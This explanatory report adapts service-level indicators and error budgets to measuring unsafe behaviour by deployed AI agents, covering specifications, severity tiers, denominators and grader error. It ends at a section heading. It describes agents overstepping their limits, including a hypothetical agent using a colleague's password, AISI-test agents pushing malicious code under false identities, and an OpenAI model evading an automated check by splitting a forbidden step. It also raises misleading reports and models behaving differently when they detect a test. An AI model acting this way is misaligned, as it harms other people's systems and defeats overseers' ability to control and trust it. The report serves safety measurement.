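# Safety service-level indicators for AI agents

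## What is a service-level indicator, and what changes when it measures the safety of an AI agent?

A service-level indicator (SLI) is a number that measures how well a running service is performing, usually the share of events that went well or badly. Engineers who run large websites and databases use SLIs to decide whether a service is healthy enough to change. A safety SLI applies this idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. It is the rate at which a deployed agent behaves unsafely, computed continuously from the agent's actions. Operators compare that rate with a threshold when they decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw the agent.

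The vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that Google developed for operating its own services.

### Indicator, objective, agreement and error budget

Many numbers can serve as an indicator, but Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. The usual example is successful web requests divided by all web requests. The result ranges from 0% (nothing works) to 100% (nothing is broken), and any alerting tool needs only a numerator, a denominator and a threshold.

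Google distinguishes an indicator's specification, which is what engineers want to know, from its implementation, which is how they measure it. For example, a specification might be "the share of home-page requests that load within 100 milliseconds". Engineers can compute this from the server's log, but the log misses requests that never reached the server. Automated browsers that fetch the page at intervals will catch those failures, but may miss problems that affect only some users. Code in each visitor's browser comes closest to measuring what people experience, but it needs its own recording system. The three methods can give different percentages for the same specification. The distinction matters a good deal for safety, because "the agent did nothing unsafe" is easy to write as a specification, but server logs don't record whether an action was unsafe.

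A service-level objective (SLO) is the target that an indicator must meet over a stated period, for instance 99.9% over four weeks. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the objective, such as a rebate when the provider misses it. People often confuse the two. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the provider misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is an objective.

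The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows: one minus the target, times the number of events. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, works it out for a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks under a 99.9% objective:

(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 permitted failures

Allowing a thousand failures is deliberate. Google argues that 100% is the wrong target because components inevitably fail, each further "nine" of reliability costs more and benefits users less, and a team allowed no failures could not update its software.

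An error budget policy turns this tolerance into a rule. Under Thurgood's policy, written for an example game service, releases go ahead as long as the service meets its objective. If the service exceeds its error budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within the objective. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting them removes the most common cause of failure. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem, a review of what went wrong. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about how to calculate the budget.

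### An invented coding agent

A hypothetical coding agent handles 1,000,000 tasks a month for software companies. Each task starts when a developer types an instruction, such as a request to repair a failing test. The agent consists of a language model and tools for searching and editing files, running commands, installing packages and opening pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers then review). The model picks a tool, receives the result, and repeats this until it writes a closing report. The full record of one such run is its trajectory, which contains the instructions, the model's reasoning where available, and every action with its result.

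Suppose that in one task the test fails because it needs a database the agent can't access. The agent searches the disk, finds another developer's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and gets the test to pass. It then truthfully reports that the test now works. Every command returned a success code, and an availability indicator would count the task as a good event. A safety indicator should count it as a bad event, because nobody authorised the agent to use that password.

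A 99.9% safety objective would give this agent's operator a budget of 1,000 unsafe tasks a month. The arithmetic is the same as for web requests, but it relies on assumptions about uptime that don't hold for agent safety.

### Someone has to judge each failure

In Google's worked example, deciding what counts as a failure takes no judgement, because web servers attach a status code to each response. The indicator counts codes from 500 to 599, which mean a server error, as failures and everything else as successes. Some tools for generative AI use the same approach. OpenSearch's *SLOs*, the documentation of a monitoring product, gives an example target that 99.9% of generative AI invocations succeed over 28 days. It illustrates "good" as requests that return no error, so the task with the borrowed password would count as good.

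The software package *agent-sre*, which applies objectives and error budgets to agents, lists calls that return "success" with a wrong answer among the ways agents fail differently from ordinary services. Yet in its sample code, the package only calculates the error budget, and the operator's own program has to supply a true-or-false value for whether the agent succeeded.

Reliability engineering has an indicator closer to safety, called correctness, which tracks whether a system returned the right answer. Google suggests two ways to measure it. Engineers can feed in data whose correct output they already know and count the matches, or they can sample real inputs and recompute the answers by an independent and probably more resource-intensive method. Google adds that the second way assumes such a method is possible and practical. That assumption is doubtful for safety, because no independent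 calculation returns "safe" or "unsafe" for a trajectory, so the operator has to rely on a reader to judge it.

That reader, called the grader, is a model or person that labels sampled trajectories as safe or unsafe so that the operator can compute a rate. A monitor is an automated check that runs over live traffic and raises alerts. Both make two kinds of mistake, passing real failures and flagging harmless work. The two-by-two table below separates these mistakes. Its figures are invented and based on a month in which a grader read all 1,000,000 of the coding agent's tasks and 1,000 of them were truly unsafe.

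| | Truly unsafe | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the task | 800 (caught) | 9,990 (false alarms) | 10,790 |
| Grader passes the task | 200 (missed) | 989,010 (correctly passed) | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four terms come straight from this table.

- Prevalence is the true share of tasks (or of turns, or actions) that contain the failure: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
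- Recall is the share of real failures that the grader catches: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 989,010 out of 999,000, or 99%. The remaining 1% is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures: 800 out of 10,790, or about 7.4%.

When harmless tasks outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, more than nine in ten flags from a grader with 80% recall and 99% specificity are wrong, because false alarms on harmless tasks far outnumber the unsafe tasks it catches. An operator who published the flagged share as the unsafe rate would report about 1.08% and conclude that the agent had exceeded its budget tenfold, when its true rate of 0.1% was exactly on target.

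The raw count of flags also changes little when the number of unsafe tasks changes. If unsafe tasks doubled to 2,000 and the grader stayed the same, flags would rise by only about 7%, from 10,790 to 11,580. An operator who knows the grader's recall and specificity can correct for this, within limits. Counting server errors doesn't involve this problem.

### One failure can outweigh a thousand others

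Reliability engineers know that some requests matter more than others. Google notes that a billing request matters more than a routine check for notifications, and suggests separate objectives for separate classes, such as 99.99% for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones, a tenfold difference in permitted failures. The coding agent's failures vary much more in severity, from reading a file outside the project folder and doing nothing with it to erasing a customer's production database. Under a budget of 1,000 unsafe tasks, both count the same, so a month of erased databases would be as acceptable as a month of stray file reads.

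A plain count of incidents doesn't show how serious each one was. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, with 19 related actions. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. A rate of 10 in 122 gives that run the same weight as each of the other nine. The article also warns that the rate doesn't apply to products on the market, because the testers allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards.

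Engineers met a milder version of this problem with latency, the time a service takes to respond. Average latency can look fine while a minority of users wait far too long. In an example from Google, the typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests are twenty times slower. Engineers solve this by tracking high percentiles, which works because latency is measured in milliseconds. Harm has no comparable unit, so someone has to define a severity scale before anyone can look at its upper end. Operators who define one can then give each tier its own budget.

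### The agent can respond to the measurement

Counting a web server's errors does not change how many it returns, but measuring an AI agent's behavior may change that behavior. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in deployment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It does not by itself show that a model behaves better because it has detected a test. But if the coding agent avoided other people's passwords only when a task looked like a test, an indicator computed from tests would be too low, and running more tests would not correct it.

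The agent also produces part of the evidence, because the trajectory that the grader reads includes the agent's reasoning and closing report. In the password example, an honest report and a misleading one could both contain the sentence "the test now works". A grader that relied on the report and skimmed the commands would mark the task as passed.

### The worst failures may not occur in a month's data

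Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coding agent destroys a customer's production data once in every 5,000,000 tasks. At 1,000,000 tasks a month, the operator should expect 0.2 such events a month, and if tasks fail independently, the chance of a month with none is about 82%. If the grader read only 10,000 randomly chosen tasks a month, the chance that a given month's sample included such an event would be about 0.2%.

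Rare disasters also affect uptime, but they show up clearly in the error count. Google describes an example company whose database server fails once in five years. The failure takes 20 hours to repair, produces an estimated 72,000 errors and uses up 65% of a four-week error budget. The destroyed production data, by contrast, counts as one unsafe task out of a permitted 1,000. Thurgood's 20% rule would require a postmortem only if a single incident involved more than 200 unsafe tasks. Any sensible operator would investigate after the first, but not because of the error budget.

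### A recent transfer, and no settled standard

This vocabulary has only recently been applied to agents, and even more recently to their safety. In *AgentSLA*, Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) proposed a machine-readable language for service-level agreements with AI agents and observed that there was no consensus on what quality means for such systems. Their language lets each metric include an uncertainty value, which is sensible because an agent can answer the same request differently each time. Their worked example, though, concerns speed rather than safety, with a target of one second on average for the first piece of a reply to arrive.

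In August 2026, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron went further in *The CASE Framework*, a preprint on governing agents inside companies. They apply the error budget formula to an agent's decisions and count scope violations and policy breaches against the budget along with ordinary failures. They also replace the release freeze, which suits a service that fails mostly because of new releases but would leave a misbehaving agent running. Instead, they tie the agent's autonomy to the remaining budget, so that it gets more scope while the budget is healthy and more human review as the budget runs down. To their knowledge, nobody had stated this as a governance mechanism before. The formula still adds cost overruns and policy breaches together as if they were the same kind of thing, and it depends on someone counting them correctly.

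By December 2026 no standards body appears to have settled on a set of safety indicators for agents. Rao and colleagues, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, reported a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring AI systems after deployment. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty of the measurements altogether.

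The newest official guidance in the United States is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, published on 16 October 2026. (It uses "super intelligence" where older documents use "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order prescribes the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, and a near-miss, which stops short of one. Under the guidance, organisations should establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for both,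 but they choose the indicators themselves. The guidance lists incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

Elsewhere at NIST, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is producing voluntary guidelines meant to inform industry-led standards for agents. Some of NIST's recent work on agents deals with identity, authentication and authorisation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) contributed to this work in late October. An operator who wants a safety indicator today has to define it in-house.

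## What should be counted as a safety failure, and out of how many?

An operator who defines a safety indicator in-house has to start with a written specification, because one reviewer may call a stray file read unsafe while another reserves the word for a lost database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this specification is harder to write for agents than for most machines. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition requires an agreed idea of failure, a known pattern of demands on the system and a fixed range of operating conditions, none of which exists yet for agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it can meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and users around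 it keep changing. The paper offers its metrics as a working measure until the field agrees on something firmer, and an operator's specification is provisional in the same way.

### What a specification has to settle

A usable specification fixes the event, its severity, the denominator, the time window, the traffic included and a rule for doubtful cases.

A safety failure should be defined specifically enough that a grader can tell from the trajectory whether it occurred, such as "used a password that nobody issued to the agent" rather than "behaved unsafely". The operator also has to choose between counting conduct and counting consequences. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, count a violation when an airline's customer service agent skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference, even though the caller is the account holder and no harm follows. They count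 it because an impostor who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut.

Other industries divide failures by a measure of exposure to risk. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and flight hours are a sensible measure because an aircraft's risk accumulates while it flies. An agent's activity varies much more from hour to hour, since it may spend one hour waiting for a program to finish and the next running a thousand commands. The usual alternatives to hours are tasks, conversation turns and single actions.

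The language that Jouneaux and Cabot designed for agreements with AI agents already lets users specify the length of the time window, in units such as seconds or messages, and the function that combines the measurements, such as an average or a median. A separate "drift" metric is the current window's value minus the previous window's, so an agreement can limit how quickly the agent gets worse as well as how bad it may be.

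Rules for doubtful cases help stop a grader from counting harmless tasks as safety failures. Rabanser and colleagues told their language-model grader that showing users data they asked for is not a privacy violation and that an operation the user confirmed is not unauthorised. Cancelling a booking counts as a failure only if the agent actually cancelled it and the customer neither requested nor confirmed the change.

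The table below is a full specification for the coding agent that handles 1,000,000 tasks a month. All of it is invented.

| Part | Specification of the "unauthorised action rate" |
|---|---|
| Event | A task in which the agent carried out at least one action that neither the developer's instruction nor the operator's written policy allowed. Examples are using a credential that nobody issued to the agent, changing files outside the project, sending project data to an outside address and switching off a check. The task counts even if it succeeded and nobody came to harm. |
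| Severity | Minor: the agent only read something. Serious: it used or changed something, and the owner can fully undo the effect. Critical: the owner cannot undo the effect, or customer data reached someone with no right to it. Each task counts once, at its worst tier, and the operator reports each tier separately. |
| Denominator | All tasks in which the agent used at least one tool, including tasks that failed, timed out or ended when the developer cancelled them. Work by a helper agent belongs to the task that started it. |
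| Time window | One calendar month. A failure that comes to light later goes into the month in which the action took place, and the operator republishes that month's figure. |
| Traffic | All customer tasks in production, with a separate figure for each version of the agent. Internal tests and staged attacks stay out. Graders read 10,000 tasks a month, drawn at random with equal chances. Tasks with incomplete records stay in the sample, and the operator reports their share as "unreadable". |
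| Doubtful cases | Two people read the trajectory separately, and a third decides if they disagree. If permission remains unclear, the task counts as a failure. An instruction counts as permission only for things that the developer has the right to grant. Attempts that a control stopped go to a separate indicator. |

Under this specification, the task with the borrowed password counts as one serious failure, provided that it exposed no customer data and the database's owner can undo whatever the test changed. It counts once even if the agent logged in five times. It would still be a failure if the developer had typed "use any password you can find", because the developer had no right to hand out a colleague's password. If the database had refused the login, the task would count as a blocked attempt instead.

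A drawback of this specification is that splitting failures into three tiers can leave only a handful in each. If 0.1% of tasks are unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe tasks across all three tiers. The target for each tier is a separate decision.

### Which indicators count harm, and which only precede it

Unauthorised actions are one candidate among several. The next table sets out the main ones as they would apply to the coding agent.

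| Indicator | What the operator counts | Harm or precursor? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Tasks that cost someone data, money, privacy or working time | Harm |
| Unauthorised actions | Tasks in which the agent did something that nobody had permitted | Precursor, and sometimes harm in itself |
| Actions outside the task's scope | Tasks in which the agent did permitted things that the request did not call for | Precursor |
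| False reports | Closing reports that misstate what the agent did or achieved | Precursor, and harm once someone relies on the report |
| Blocked attempts | Attempts that a permission check or a monitor stopped | Precursor |
| Human interventions | Tasks that a person paused, corrected or stopped | Precursor |
| Share of traffic monitored | Tasks that a monitor read, divided by all tasks | Neither: it describes the measurement |
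| Time to review | Time between an action and a person's examination of it | Neither: it describes the measurement |

Operators most want to prevent harm, but harm alone is a poor indicator because it arrives late and depends partly on luck. In the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, but an indicator that counted only harm would have been zero. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. For example, one person refused malicious code that they might have approved on a busier day.

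Unauthorised actions and actions outside the task's scope overlap, but an agent can commit either without the other. Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to repair one test, and the agent also reformats forty other files in the same project. It had permission to edit those files, but the developer now has forty extra changes to review. Logging in with the borrowed password was the reverse case, because it served the task but nobody had authorised it. If an operator merges the two indicators, there will be so many out-of-scope actions that the unauthorised ones are hard to see.

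False reports should be counted separately because they can hide every other kind of failure. Rabanser and colleagues include a similar constraint for general assistants, which prohibits stating false information as fact or misquoting a tool's output. To detect false reports from the coding agent, a grader would have to compare its closing report with the commands it ran and their results, which takes longer than reading either alone.

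Operators disagree about whether to count blocked attempts as failures. Under the rules that Rabanser and colleagues wrote for general assistants, harmful code is not a violation if a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) stops it before it runs. That suits a study of consequences, but it leaves out a warning sign, and NIST and its partner agencies, in their October guidance, ask organisations to define indicators for near-misses too. A rising number of blocked attempts can mean that the agent tries more often, that the controls catch more, or both. In an invented example, controls stop 400 attempts in January and 700 in February, while graders find 100 completed violations in each month. The agent got worse, because total attempts rose from 500 to 800, but the controls improved, stopping 87.5% of attempts instead of 80%. The operator needs both the number of attempts and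 the share stopped to see this, and the calculation assumes that the graders found every violation that got through.

A drop in human interventions is similarly ambiguous. The agent may be behaving better, or reviewers may have tired and started approving its work without reading it.

A safety indicator needs to be accompanied by figures on how well the measurement itself is working. In the AISI test, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. Reporting only that hour would make the oversight look much faster than it was, because agents had been acting against outsiders for about three days. AISI had no real-time monitor for the evaluation and has since said it is introducing one.

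### What two existing tools measure

The software package *agent-sre* has seven built-in indicator types: task success, correct tool calls, response time, cost per task, policy compliance, delegation chain length and the rate of factual errors. Policy compliance is meant to detect safety violations and corresponds roughly to unauthorised actions in the table above. Delegation chain length, with an example target of at most three hops between agents, is a precursor because a long chain is not harmful in itself.

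The documentation treats policy violations in three ways that are hard to reconcile. The example target for compliance is 100%, which leaves no error budget. Elsewhere, every violation counts against the agent's error budget, which one sample configuration sets at 0.5% of events. That would allow the coding agent 5,000 violations in a month of 1,000,000 tasks. A sample release plan automatically withdraws a new version after a single violation. Each rule could be right for some kind of violation, which is a reason to define severity tiers before configuring the software.

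Jouneaux and Cabot start from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics. They add two groups for AI agents, one for sustainability and one for properties of the output, such as conciseness and consistency. They also add autonomy (how much the agent needs to involve the user) and place fairness under reliability. Their core metrics include accuracy, speed, resistance to altered inputs, bias, and energy and water use. These measure a model's answers and the resources used to produce them, but little of what an agent does to other people's files or accounts. Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge as a limitation that users can't yet add their own metrics. An operator could use the language's structure of thresholds, windows and preconditions, but would have to extend the language to include a rule about borrowed passwords.

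### Measuring safety apart from average success

Rabanser and colleagues went further towards a safety indicator. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they use "safety" narrowly, for how well an agent limits the damage when something goes wrong in normal use. Deliberate attacks are outside their scope. Their safety score has two parts:

Compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

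Harm severity score = 1 − average severity weight of the tasks with a violation

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts, so a pile of small errors can't outweigh one grave error within the same task. Higher scores are better in both parts, and they combine as follows:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

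The product on the right is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, a standard definition of risk. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and a good average would hide it. They instead treat safety as a separate, hard constraint against any decline.

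The same problem recurs inside the safety score, though. Take two invented agents that each complete 1,000 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity violations | 16 | 26 |
| Medium-severity violations | 3 | 0 |
| High-severity violations | 1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Harm severity score | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.9935 | 0.9935 |

If a safety score counts one grave violation as equal to four minor ones, an agent that destroyed a database can get the same score as an agent that committed only four minor violations. Any fixed set of weights makes some number of minor violations equivalent to a grave one. The specification for the coding agent avoids this by not combining the severity tiers into one score.

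The boundaries between tiers also matter. The grader in this study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers then gave scores above 5.5 and up to 8 the medium weight, so an error in the "high" range counted for half the maximum.

They applied their metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web, handles files and runs code. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The most recent leading models violated constraints much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging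 or refunding the wrong amount. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months. Someone who looked only at the average would have missed the improvement in safety, and could miss a decline in the same way.

The choice of tasks also affected the result. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Safety scores improved for almost all agents when the faulty tasks were removed. Each model attempted the 26 tasks five times, which gave 130 customer service runs per model under normal conditions. That is enough to compare common violations but far too few to measure something that happens once in 10,000 tasks. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement, which the researchers leave for future work to check against human judgement.

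### How the denominator changes the message

A reader can calculate several defensible rates from the same set of events in the AISI test. The counts below come from AISI or from subtracting one of its figures from another.

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |
| Affected runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
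| Affected runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Affected runs of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one affected run | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |

Some runs contained several actions, so 0.16 actions per run doesn't mean that 16% of runs went wrong. The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many times AISI ran each model, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. It doesn't describe any single model, so a company deciding whether to deploy one needs the figures in that model's row.

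Dividing by actions would give the lowest failure rate. If each run had contained 500 actions (a hypothetical number), the 19 unsanctioned actions would make up 0.03% of 61,000, and a press release could truthfully claim that 99.97% of actions stayed within bounds.

A rate per action can also stay flat while each task becomes more likely to include an unsafe action. Suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 100,000 is unsafe, independently of the others. If the coding agent takes 20 actions per task, about 0.02% of its tasks contain an unsafe action, or 200 a month. If a new version has the same rate per action but takes on longer work that needs 200 actions per task, the share rises to about 0.2%, or 2,000 tasks a month. The operator can also lower the rate per action just by having the agent take more small, harmless steps.

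The numerator also needs care because AISI found that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. Ten affected runs therefore provide less information than ten unrelated failures would, and a calculation that assumes independence will make the rate look more precise than it is.

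All these rates come from a test in which AISI relaxed the usual safeguards and gave the agents a difficult hacking challenge. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so multiplying the coding agent's 1,000,000 monthly tasks by 8.2% would not give an operator a meaningful estimate of failures in production.

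### Harm that no single action contains

Counting actions one by one can also miss a harmful sequence in which every action is acceptable on its own. The coding agent might read a settings file, copy part of it into a report, and publish the report on a page, all with permission. If the copied part was a customer's secret key, the agent has leaked it. A grader would record three good events if it saw each action separately, but one bad task if it read the whole trajectory.

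OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes real failures of this kind. The company had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one task, it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then published its results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only in an internal channel. In another, it got around an automated check by dividing a forbidden step into parts that the check did not detect. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these behaviours, partly because the company had designed them around models that worked for shorter periods.

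OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and trained this one to retain them. The main change to the measurement was a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. An operator who counts human interventions would therefore need to record confirmed alarms separately from those that users dismissed.

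OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, though the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The account is useful evidence that reading whole trajectories helps, but it contains no counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate the monitor's recall.

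The severity ratings are also open to question. The misses that OpenAI rated as low severity included failed attempts to connect to other employees' machines without good reason, and a command that would have stopped every process the model could reach if it had not timed out. An operator who rated actions by the harm they could have caused might rate both higher. Two companies that each report "no serious failures" may therefore use different scales, and readers can compare their figures only if both publish their definitions.

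Judging whole trajectories is difficult when agents run for days or weeks. If the operator waits for the task to finish, a failure on the second day may not appear in the indicator until the following month. Grading each day's record separately avoids this delay but misses harmful sequences that span two days. One solution is to count each day as a unit in the denominator, give the grader the full record through that day, and assign any failure to the day the harmful sequence is completed.

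## How far can the graders behind the number be trusted?

A grader has to apply the operator's specification to thousands of trajectories. When the true rate is low, the grader's false alarms can inflate the measured rate tenfold, as in the hypothetical month of 1,000,000 tasks, so the operator has to correct for them.

### Recovering a low rate from an imperfect grader

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 of the coding agent's tasks contain a critical failure, and that the grader has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 tasks, it catches 8 of the 10 failures. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless tasks, which is about 100. The operator sees about 108 flags, of which 8 are real failures. The precision is about 7%, the same as in the earlier example, because the false-positive rate and the failure rate are both ten times lower.

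An operator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards from the flags. The flagged rate consists of real failures that the grader caught and harmless tasks that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this equation for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and first served to correct the results of screening tests:

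prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.00108. The numerator is 0.00108 + 0.999 − 1, or about 0.00008, and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.799. Dividing them gives the true rate of 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model graders.

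The correction subtracts the false alarms that the operator expects. Here they make up 100 of the 108 flags, so a small error in the expected number changes the remainder a lot. The next table uses the same 108 flags and changes only what the operator believes about the grader.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 99.90% (true) | 10.0 |
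| 80% | 99.91% | 22.5 |
| 80% | 99.89% | −2.5 |
| 70% | 99.90% | 11.4 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity more than doubles the estimate or pushes it below zero, while an error of 10 percentage points in recall changes it by about a seventh.

Operators estimate a grader's specificity by having people label harmless tasks and counting how many the grader flagged. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give, estimating the example's rate to within 5 per 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 2.4 million labeled harmless tasks, even if the operator had unlimited traffic and knew the recall exactly. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error is about 78 per 100,000, nearly eight times the rate. A random sample of 2.4 million tasks would contain about 240 failures, so an operator who could label that many could estimate the rate directly, without the grader.

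Impossible estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits recommendation systems that suggest items missing from the catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable for measuring how often two reviews of a paper make similar points. On a safety dashboard, though, that zero would look like a month without failures.

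The operator can avoid the problem by having people read every flagged trajectory. In the example, they would read 108 trajectories, discard 100 and keep 8. Dividing 8 by the recall of 80% gives a rate of 10 per 100,000. If the readers judge correctly, this estimate depends on the grader's recall but not its specificity. If the true recall were 40% instead of 80%, the same 8 confirmed failures would mean a rate of 20 per 100,000. For an agent that handles 1,000,000 tasks a month, people would have to read about 1,080 trajectories a month, which a small team could manage.

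### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

A grader's precision is usually much higher on a published benchmark than it would be in production, because benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of failures. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes five collections of labelled agent trajectories in which between 41% and 53% of the trajectories are unsafe. This balance is useful for comparing graders because it supplies plenty of failures to catch.

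*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested five graders on 5,219 trajectories from four benchmarks. On the R-Judge benchmark, 99.2% of the flags raised by the language model GLM-5.2 were correct. The published figures imply 2 false alarms among 266 harmless trajectories, a rate of about 0.75%. At the same error rates, if 10 of every 100,000 tasks were failures, GLM-5.2 would raise about 9 correct flags and 750 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

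Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, but it does depend on the kind of failure. GLM-5.2 caught 88% of unsafe trajectories on R-Judge and 31% on MCPHunt, which tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one service to another. JEV, a model that returns fixed-choice answers without explanations, ranged from 64% to 99% across the four benchmarks. An operator who used the 88% from R-Judge to estimate the number of failures like those in MCPHunt would underestimate it almost threefold.

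Graders also sometimes return no usable answer. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave a valid judgement on only 59% of the trajectories. Its 98.7% accuracy on one benchmark covers only 151 of 500 cases, and the other 349 may well have been harder. The operator should report the share of cases without a usable answer, as with unreadable records.

### How well graders agree with people

Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its labels with human labels, which are also uncertain. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people independently judged 160 agent trajectories as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80% of them. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, matched the individual human labels 78% of the time, so it disagreed with a person about as often as two people disagreed with each other. When the two people agreed, the grader matched their label 85% of the time.

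Agreement was much higher in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer. Two people agreed on 210 of 216 trajectories, and the automated grader differed from them on only 8 of those 210. They had a separate safety criterion for each case, whereas the people in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* judged more generally whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries. The higher agreement fits the idea that specific criteria make grading easier, but the studies don't prove it because the tasks and the people also differed.

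A larger model isn't necessarily a better grader. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a phone, compared five alternative graders on the same 128 trajectories. Larger models agreed with people no better than the original grader did, and GPT-5.4 in particular rejected too many successful runs. That study graded task success, which is usually easier to see than harm. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. When GPT-4o mini looked for unnecessary actions with possible side effects, only about 7% of its flags were right, compared with more than 60% when it judged success. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but side effects are closer than task success to what a safety indicator measures.

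High agreement can also mean very little when failures are rare. If 10 in 100,000 of the coding agent's tasks contained a failure, a program that passed every task would agree with a perfect human reader 99.99% of the time, but its recall would be zero. A validation study therefore has to report recall separately, which requires known failures to test the grader on.

### Testing a grader on planted and collected failures

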